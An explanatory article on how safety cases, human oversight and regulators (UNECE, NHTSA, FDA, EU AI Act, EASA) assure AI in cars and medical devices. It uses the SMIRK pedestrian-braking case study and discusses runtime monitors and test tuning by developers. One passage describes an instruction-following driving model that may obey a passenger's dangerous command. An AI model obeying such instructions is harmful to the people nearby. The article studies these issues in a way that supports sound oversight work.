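If a person makes good software perform worse, the obvious remedy is to let the software work alone. In 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave 180 radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them, and their average performance did not improve. The researchers concluded that hospitals should usually give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to both. The same argument applies to driving, because people may be unable to stay attentive in a car that needs them only once a month. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so nobody can wrongly assume that a passenger will take over.

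A person who supervises a system in name only can protect its manufacturer more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a supervisor a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they could barely control.

A trial compares people and software only on the cases it includes. A human supervisor is there partly for other cases, such as a new scanner or an unusual road closure, where the software may do far worse than its average. The supervisor may also have information that the software lacks. In Agarwal's experiment, radiologists' diagnoses improved when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Removing the supervisor also leaves the automatic fallback as the only protection, and in Wuhan the fallback left passengers stranded in traffic.

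The share of errors a human supervisor catches should be measured rather than assumed. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the scans, and a hospital could similarly test radiologists by adding wrong software marks to old mammograms with known outcomes. If the radiologists caught 50 out of 100 wrong marks, the true rate would probably be between 40% and 60%, and the hospital could use that estimate to decide how many errors the software may make. Carmakers can't safely steer cars towards obstacles on public roads to see whether customers react, so the evidence about drivers has to come from simulators, test tracks and records of when they stepped in.

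## How is the evidence assembled into a safety case?

A carmaker may have test scores, simulator results, proofs about its controller and studies of its drivers. Each supports a different claim, and none shows on its own that the car is safe. Engineers connect them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. To write one, they have to explain why a particular test result is a reason to believe that the car is safe.

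### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car can stop within 12 metres from 30 mph". Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as measurements from 50 brake tests. The argument is the reasoning that connects them, in this case why the results of 50 stops on a test track should hold for the next stop on a street. Engineers divide the top claim into smaller claims until they can support each one directly with evidence.

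Take a function that brakes for pedestrians in a car whose driver remains responsible. Its makers might claim that on dry city streets in daylight, at up to 30 mph, it fails to brake for a pedestrian in at most one of 10,000 encounters and rarely brakes for nothing. They could divide the claim as follows:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One failure in 10,000 encounters is few enough | Hazard analysis and crash statistics |
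| The detector finds the pedestrian early enough | 30,000 separate recorded encounters without a miss |
| Once the detector finds her, the car stops in time | Brake tests and an analysis of electronic faults |
| The car rarely brakes for nothing | A count of false alarms in road trials |
| The function switches off and warns the driver in rain or darkness | Tests of the runtime monitor |
| All of this stays true after an update | Repeat tests before each release, and records from cars in use |

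The makers also have to argue that these sub-claims are enough. They might say that the car can fail to brake only if the detector misses the pedestrian, the car does not act on the detection, or the function is running outside its operating conditions. A reviewer can challenge this argument even if every test result is correct. For example, no sub-claim covers a driver cancelling the braking by pressing the accelerator.

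The assumption most likely to fail is that the 30,000 recorded encounters resemble those on the road. By the rule of three, they support a miss rate of at most one in 10,000, but only for encounters of the same kind. Suppose that 1% of real encounters involve people who do not appear in the recordings, such as wheelchair users, and that the detector misses one in 20 of them. These encounters alone would cause five misses per 10,000 encounters, five times the target, but the test record would still be perfect because the recordings include none of them.

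### The six stages of AMLAS

The detector has only one row in the table, but it needs its own safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, explains how to build one in six stages, each ending with a written argument. The last column of the table shows what a Swedish team produced when it followed this guidance for SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*).

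| Stage | What the team produces | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The safety requirements that the learned component must meet | Do not miss pedestrians; do not brake for other objects |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements, and a review of them | For example, miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, separate sets for development, internal tests and verification, and checks on all three | 4,928 simulated scenes with a pedestrian and 100 with simple shapes |
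| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of design choices, and internal test results | A network with about 7.5 million weights |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that had no influence on training | Tests by engineers who had not developed the network |
| 6. Deployment | Tests inside the whole system, and a log of known errors | 38 simulated encounters, and a note that the network struggles with distant children |

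Teams repeat stages when they find problems. If verification shows that a network misses people in wheelchairs, the team may have to collect new data or change the requirements.

Hawkins and colleagues limit AMLAS to the learned component. They take the vehicle's safety requirements, including the acceptable level of risk, as given, and state this as an assumption in the argument. A team could therefore complete all six stages correctly for a detector whose requirement was wrong.

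### What the SMIRK case shows

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers published both the software and the complete safety case. They chose very easy operating conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stays upright and moves in a straight line. The safety case still needed all 34 items that AMLAS prescribes.

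When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, the network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A runtime monitor, which the team calls a safety cage, blocks automatic braking if the detected object differs too much from the training data. The team wanted the cage because a driver can often brake herself if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can do almost nothing if the car brakes hard for no reason.

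The verification engineers tested the network on 208,884 images of people and shapes that were not in its training data. Without the cage, it failed a requirement because false detections within 80 metres came to 0.21% of images, above the limit of 0.1%. The cage reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, which was still within the limits.

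The team's results for each type of pedestrian show that 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses caused by the cage were images of a construction worker, the only man in the verification set. The men in the development data wore casual or business clothes, so the cage probably treated the worker as an unfamiliar object. The car avoided him in all four braking tests in which he appeared. But the cage, which was meant to improve safety, had made the system worse at recognising road workers, and the overall figures that the team compared with its requirements did not show this.

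The case is also inconsistent about how often SMIRK may miss pedestrians. The written requirement allows it to miss a pedestrian in two or more of five successive images in at most 1% of sequences, but the team used a limit of 3% in the results. The system with the cage scored 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the written requirement, and the paper does not mention the difference.

In the braking tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 encounters with pedestrians, but the car still hit two of the pedestrians. It hit one, a woman running towards it from 20 metres away, at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Both encounters passed because the test required only that the car start to brake. SMIRK did not brake for any of the shapes in the other 13 encounters.

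Borg and colleagues conclude that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's narrow conditions, but warn against ever using the system in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contained only pedestrians and five simple shapes, without the dogs, bins and posters of people found on a real roadside. The safety case also leaves out deliberate attacks and people sitting or lying on the road.

### A case for the whole product

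The standard UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation, first published the standard in 2020, and Philip Koopman led the drafting. Developers have to cover the learned components as well as matters such as maintenance, remote staff, passengers and what happens after a crash. UL 4600 gives them long lists of hazards and common mistakes to consider, but it sets no acceptable crash rate and prescribes no particular test.

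It also requires safety performance indicators, which attach a measurement and a threshold to claims in the case, so that a company can tell when a claim has become false. Suppose a company claims that its detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and its cars then record 50,000 encounters. If the company expects about five misses but finds 12, the claim is very probably wrong, because a true rate of one in 10,000 would produce 12 or more only about 0.5% of the time. The company then has to correct the car or the case, even if nobody has been hurt.

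For Waymo, one such indicator could be the share of stopped school buses that its cars pass illegally. But indicators work only for failures that someone can detect, and the log may contain no record of a pedestrian whom the detector never found.

### Cars that take instructions

Engineers often reuse parts of earlier safety cases as templates, called patterns. Some newer driving models accept spoken or typed instructions from passengers, which creates hazards that the older patterns don't cover. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who tells the car to reverse when someone is behind it. The car may perceive the person correctly and still obey.

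An instruction such as "turn left" may be safe now and fatal two seconds later, so a list of forbidden instructions would not solve the problem. The researchers therefore add instructions to the hazard analysis. For nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection, they ask what would happen if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction. They propose one pattern for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones, because a car could reject every dangerous instruction simply by refusing them all.

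The team applied the patterns to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in the CARLA simulator, but did not measure how often it refuses a dangerous instruction. They give no risk rating to events that involve safe instructions because they regard these as harmless. That seems too lenient, since a car that ignores a passenger who shouts "stop" after spotting a child could kill the child. They leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to later work.

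### What the driverless-car companies have published

Driverless vehicle companies have mostly published their methods for building safety cases, not the cases themselves. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, released a safety case framework in 2021 with five main claims: its vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Waymo published its approach in 2023. According to The Verge Today, a spokesperson said that companies typically share safety cases with regulators because the documents often contain sensitive business information.

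According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo sets acceptance criteria for several layers of hazards, assesses the credibility of its own safety case, and considers both predictions made before a release and results observed afterwards. Waymo (2025) later described the twelve acceptance criteria it uses to decide whether its software is ready for the road. Outsiders can therefore see the kinds of question Waymo asks before a release, but not all the evidence behind its answers.

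In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its safety case programme. EVMagz reports that the auditors compared the programme with an industry guide to assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. Such an audit can show that Waymo has a sound procedure for building its case, but not that every claim in the case is true. A month later, Waymo recalled its cars for driving past stopped school buses.

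Secrecy is common even when little is at stake. Borg and colleagues report that the SMIRK project team largely removed the record of who had contributed what because the companies involved worried about liability, although the software would never control a real car. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each safety case, and that a registry keep the approved versions so that regulators can compare them. The registry would help regulators more than the public unless the public could also read it.

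### Who looks for the mistakes?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Independent advisers had approved the work without checking it properly.

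One remedy is to record doubts, called defeaters, in the case itself. An engineer might write that the detector misses road workers, which would make a claim false, or that some test images have wrong labels, which would weaken the evidence. She might also write that the simulator does not resemble a real road, so the evidence could be accurate and still not support the claim. The team must answer each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to challenge a case in this way until no new information is likely to overturn it.

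Defeaters make it harder to ignore a known weakness, but someone has to think of them. The SMIRK team could have recorded "the cage may reject people in work clothes" as a defeater and checked the results for it. Critics who did not build the system are more likely to think of such doubts, especially if their pay doesn't depend on the answer.

### Can confidence be added up?

A regulator would like to know how likely the top claim is to be true, but engineers can't calculate that from their confidence in the parts. Suppose a case depends on 30 sub-claims, and they are 98% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 30 claims are true is

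0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%

A safety case might depend on 30 claims, each judged 98% likely to be true. If the claims can only be false together, because of a single shared mistake, the chance that all of them are true is 98%. If no two can be false at once, it is 1 − 30 × 0.02 = 40%. Engineers rarely know which of these assumptions is closest to reality, and the 98% is itself a judgement. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that they can give implausible results.

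There is a sounder way to combine an argument with testing, but it suits conventional software better. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. If engineers already have good reasons to be 95% confident that the system contains no faults, then after n hours without failure it will probably run for another 10n hours without failing. This greatly reduces the testing a new aircraft system needs. But engineers can't start with 95% confidence that a perception network contains no faults when they already know it makes mistakes.

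### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases improve safety. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. No accident on a British platform has killed nearly as many people since. However, companies also changed their equipment and working practices, and the government replaced the regulator, so the effect of the safety cases can't be isolated.

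In 2017, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reported to NASA on whether assurance cases work. A safety case is one type of assurance case. They reviewed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners and identified seven claimed benefits, such as clearer thinking about how a system might fail. The evidence for these benefits came largely from experience and expert opinion, not from comparisons of accident rates.

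A proper comparison would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and companies that write careful safety cases are probably careful in other ways too. Even the Nimrod crash doesn't settle the question, because Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases". It would be easier to test the review process than to measure its effect on accidents. Researchers could plant errors in a safety case and count how many the assessors find.

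## What must developers show regulators?

A safety case protects the public only if someone with the power to keep the product off the market reads it and can judge it. In Europe, a carmaker needs a government authority's approval before it sells a new type of car. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and the government intervenes later if a car is found to be dangerous. In both places, makers of diagnostic AI usually need outside approval before they can sell it.

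Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet with no deaths in 100 million miles could still have 2.7 times the human death rate. These cars stay off the road if the developer must prove that they kill no more people than human drivers do, but keep driving if the regulator must prove that they kill more. Relying on correction after release also means that some people are hurt before a defect is fixed. If a regulator needs ten similar injuries to recognise a defect, it cannot act until ten people have been hurt, whether that takes a month or ten years.

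### The UN rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international rules for self-driving cars, with the same requirements under two treaties. One version, ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139, is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It doesn't change any country's law directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of such a text, and notifies the forum if it can't.

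The other document, number 137, contains UN Regulation No. 185, which falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. If one of those countries approves a car, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks, but each country still decides whether to allow driverless cars on its roads.

Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement, meaning at least 13, object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a treaty notice on 30 July 2026. A UN official quoted by AFP in The Korea Herald also expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives about one month after the vote, or late July 2026. The Global Technical Regulation has no such date because it takes effect only through national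 law.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the January draft's five main duties, which remain in the adopted rules.

| Duty | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|
| Safety management | The company finds and corrects dangers from the design stage until its cars leave service, and auditors have checked that it does |
| Safety case | The car poses no unreasonable risk within its stated operating conditions |
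| Credible tests | Results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, with reasons to trust the simulator |
| In-service monitoring | The company can detect dangerous events, investigate them and report them to the authorities |
| Data recording | The car stores safety data that investigators can retrieve and that is protected against tampering |

The duty to show that tests are credible matters because a car can pass a test in simulation and then fail the same test on a real track, as the Californian experiment showed. A manufacturer that relies on a million simulated drives now has to tell the authority how often this happens with its own simulator, or give some other reason to trust the simulator. The authority can ask for demonstrations or run further tests.

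The global rules for driverless vehicles rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group and whose explanation is minuted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The rules set no crash rate or miss rate. One requirement in the draft reads "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", which no manufacturer could demonstrate in advance. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the car must also drive at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance Britain proposed in May, which would have each manufacturer explain how it determines that level and would accept more than one method.

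Two manufacturers could therefore use different standards and both get approval. Mutual recognition also gives them an incentive to apply in the country whose regulator asks the easiest questions. Supporters of the rules can reply that a numerical limit would be of little use to an authority that couldn't check it, and that checking a limit on deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has asked for a mandate to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

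### Self-certification in the United States

American safety standards describe measurable properties of a car, such as its stopping distance. The manufacturer declares that its car meets them, and NHTSA can check the declaration later, investigate defects and order recalls. No federal standard covers how well an automated driving system must drive. Federal law therefore lets a company put a driverless car on the road without first showing anyone that it detects pedestrians. States can require more, and California's permit system gave its DMV the power to bar Waymo from freeways.

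The existing standards were mostly written for cars with human drivers, so they cause problems for cars designed without one. NHTSA has studied how 81 of them apply to such designs, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment*. Two companies have dealt with the mismatch differently.

On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, the first exemption for a commercial robotaxi. According to the law firm Hunton (2026), Zoox no longer has to meet certain requirements in eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes. In return, NHTSA can issue "Operational Authorizations" for the cars and may expand them as Zoox's driving software matures, which resembles approval before release. NHTSA doesn't have the same power over Waymo's cars, which keep a steering wheel and pedals and need no exemption. It therefore supervises Zoox's software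 more closely than Waymo's because the cars are designed differently.

Tesla certified that its Cybercab complies with every standard that applies, although the car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. According to NHTSA, the Cybercab entered commercial service on 3 September 2026, and the agency opened an audit the same day. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 cars and examines the data behind Tesla's certification, including how much it relied on Tesla's decision that some standards did not apply. The audit's findings won't establish whether the Cybercab drives safely.

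Federal performance standards for automated driving are years away. On the day of the Zoox exemption, NHTSA announced ASCEND, a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of SAE International to collect data for the first standards. Hunton advises companies to take this chance to define the standards rather than wait for NHTSA to impose them. The companies know the technology best, but they have an interest in tests their own cars will pass.

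Until then, NHTSA relies on correcting problems after release. Companies must report crashes, and NHTSA (2026) is seeking to renew that requirement for three years with less paperwork. As the record of driverless taxis shows, regulators can't calculate a crash rate from reports without mileage, and crash reports leave out violations that hurt nobody.

Defenders of the American system argue that delaying safer cars leads to more injuries. In its latest 100 million miles, Waymo's fleet had about 61 injury crashes, compared with 377 expected under the human benchmark. If people had driven those miles instead while Waymo waited six months for approval, there would have been roughly 300 more injury crashes. The argument is strong for Waymo in hindsight, but nobody could have known the figure when its first cars were deployed, and the same rules would have allowed a system that was worse than human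 drivers.

### FDA review and updates approved in advance

The FDA reviews most AI devices before sale, usually to decide whether the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker of a mammography network, for example, would compare the network's accuracy with that of an older product. A device with no predecessor, like the retinal software that diagnoses without a clinician, goes through a more demanding review. In either case, the FDA judges results that the manufacturer submits and doesn't normally run the software on its own images.

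The results apply to one version of the software. A manufacturer must normally apply again if it changes the software in a way that could significantly affect safety, which discourages improvements, including fixes. Since 2022, American law has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, describes how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application.

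Suppose the mammography company plans to retrain its network on images from new makes of X-ray machine. Its plan might allow a release only if the new version finds at least as many cancers in a fixed test set as the current one, less two percentage points. This leaves two loopholes. If each version may be two points worse than the last, five updates could take sensitivity from 80% to 70%, so the plan should compare every version with the one the FDA reviewed. The company could also keep trying. If a version that is really too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and luck affects each version separately, the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is

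1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A careful plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test cases. It also has to define what counts as performance, because checking only overall accuracy could miss a change in who gets a second reader, like the one in the Swedish trial's software.

### How should the FDA test a chatbot?

Change plans suit a product with a fixed task. Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests, can give different answers to the same question and perform tasks nobody listed. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper does not commit the agency to anything, but it is the clearest indication so far of how the FDA might regulate these devices.

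According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper measures risk by both how much the device does by itself and how much harm a wrong output could cause.

| | Limited harm if wrong | Severe harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives information** | Explains how to keep a food diary | Tells a patient whether chest pain needs an ambulance |
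| **Acts without supervision** | Books routine check-ups | Changes a patient's insulin dose |

Nobody can test every request a patient might type into an AI medical device, so the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. In the first stage, benchmarking, the device would answer standard cases that test its medical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and ability to generalise. The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check that it works in realistic conditions. For a low-risk device, that could mean a test on old patient records. Riskier devices might need to run in the background without affecting care, be tested with actors playing patients, or go through a randomised trial.

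The comparison with doctors is imperfect because correct exam answers are weaker evidence of untested abilities in a model than in a medical student. People who know enough medicine to answer correctly usually have those other abilities too. A model, however, may get many answers right without using the patient's image, as the chest X-ray study showed. The second stage is meant to catch this, but it can do so only if it requires stronger evidence than another set of stored questions.

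The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. A manufacturer might periodically repeat the benchmark against the original thresholds, or have clinicians review a sample of real conversations. Patients would get useful products sooner, but monitoring can be slow to reveal missed disease, as the screening clinic example showed.

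Many of these devices run on a large model from another company, which may change the model without involving the device maker. The paper suggests letting the model's developer voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file of information that device makers could cite. If the file stays voluntary, a developer with an unflattering record can decline to submit one.

The FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI, with a deadline of 19 October. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice. Among other difficult questions, the FDA asked whether advice to patients is inherently riskier than advice to clinicians. Patients are less likely to notice a mistake, but they may also have no clinician to ask. The agency also asked how to compare software that sends too many people to hospital with software that sends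 too few. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to draft guidance on generative AI in the fiscal year that began in October, and to finish its 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their life.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers AI in every industry but treats medical devices and cars very differently. Medical software counts as high-risk if the EU's device rules require an outside assessment, as they do for most diagnostic software. The private companies that governments appoint to do those assessments must also check that developers meet their duties under the AI Act.

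One of the manufacturer's duties under the Act is to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the product's life. The software must withstand errors and inconsistencies in its inputs and, where relevant, deliberate attacks such as adversarial examples. The manufacturer must state the software's accuracy in the instructions. The Act leaves the appropriate level to be set by technical standards and the assessor's judgement.

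The manufacturer must also provide for human oversight by designing the software so that a clinician can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output, and stop the system. The Act mentions automation bias by name. But a design can meet these requirements on paper and still fail in practice. The radiologists in the mammography experiment were free to disregard the wrong suggestions but often followed them. To find out whether oversight works, an assessor would have to ask for a similar measurement of how often clinicians follow wrong suggestions.

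These duties don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the Act requires the European Commission to take the duties into account when it writes future rules for those industries. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles already require a safety management system, set criteria for assessing simulation results, and specify the data that manufacturers must report from cars in use. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices into the same category as cars, so that device law would become the main source of AI duties for device manufacturers. They had complained about having to satisfy two overlapping laws. Critics fear that the duties will weaken if each industry writes its own version.

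The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, such as triage of emergency patients. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year after the original deadline.

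### Why aviation starts with advice to pilots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examines the network itself more closely than the other regulators do. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, sorts systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, for instance by pointing out a runway or suggesting a route. Level 2 systems work in a team with a person, carrying out some tasks under that person's oversight. Level 3 systems act with little or no supervision, and the guidance leaves them for later. EASA's first formal rule proposal on AI, published in November 2025, takes the levels in the same order and covers networks that learn from a fixed dataset before they enter service.

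Aviation's failure limits explain the caution. A failure that would destroy an airliner is allowed at most about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion hours without such a failure to show from experience alone that a system meets this limit. If the pilot can catch the mistake and the only effect is a serious increase in her workload, the limit is about once in 100,000 hours, and 300,000 hours without such a failure are enough. The "No Entry" sign detector got its lenient target in the same way. But this reasoning assumes that the pilot will notice the mistake, and experiments with drivers and radiologists suggest that regulators should test that assumption too.

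EASA's guidance asks developers to document and check every step from collecting the data to running the network on the aircraft's computer. They have to test the trained network and then test it again in the form that will fly, because converting it for a smaller computer can change its answers. They also have to estimate how much worse the network might do on new inputs than in its tests. One standard formula states that, with probability 1 − δ,

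true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent test images. For n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. Shrinking it to 0.01 points would take about 150 million images. (Sharper formulas need far fewer if the network makes almost no errors.) The formula also assumes that the new inputs come from the same conditions as the test, so it gives no protection against a first encounter with snow.

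### Should regulators test the network or the company?

| Regime | Evidence about the trained network | Evidence about the developer's process |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review | Accuracy of one version, from the manufacturer's tests | How the manufacturer will test updates, if it has a change plan |
| UN driving rules | Whatever the safety case relies on, with no set test | Audited safety management and monitoring |
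| US self-certification of cars | None required | None required before release |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Risk management, data quality and design for oversight |
| EASA's proposals | Test results and an estimated limit on errors with new inputs | Records of every step of data collection and training |

The best argument for testing the network is that the results can show that a company is wrong about its product. An audit of the team that built SMIRK, the simulated system that brakes for pedestrians, could have found no problems, but only the tests revealed that the system had trouble with a construction worker.

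A fixed test can leave out dangerous conditions. In the United States, about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Yet according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group that writes tests for emergency brakes agreed only this month that night tests with pedestrians are a priority, and the new rules would not apply until September 2028. Once a test is public, developers also tune their products to pass it, and the score stops predicting performance elsewhere.

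Auditing a developer's process copes better with change than testing its product. A driverless car's software may be several versions old by the time a regulator finishes testing it, but the company's method for testing updates lasts longer. According to a UN paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, safety systems in regulated cars don't learn while they drive. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate again before release, and an auditor can check whether it does so every time.

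But the auditors need to know what good practice looks like. When Britain and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI in 2025, they warned that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop these systems (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI*, 2025). In March 2026, Sweden's representative was still asking for clarity on how authorities should assess the use of AI. The UN driving rules rely heavily on such assessments, and the first applications could arrive in early 2027.

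A regulator could test systems on data that no developer has seen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology does this for face recognition, where companies submit their software and the institute runs it on sealed images. A sealed test for pedestrian detection would need tens of thousands of independent encounters, and cars with different cameras could not all use the same recordings. The regulator would also have to replace the encounters regularly, because a company that submits repeated versions learns something about the test from each score.
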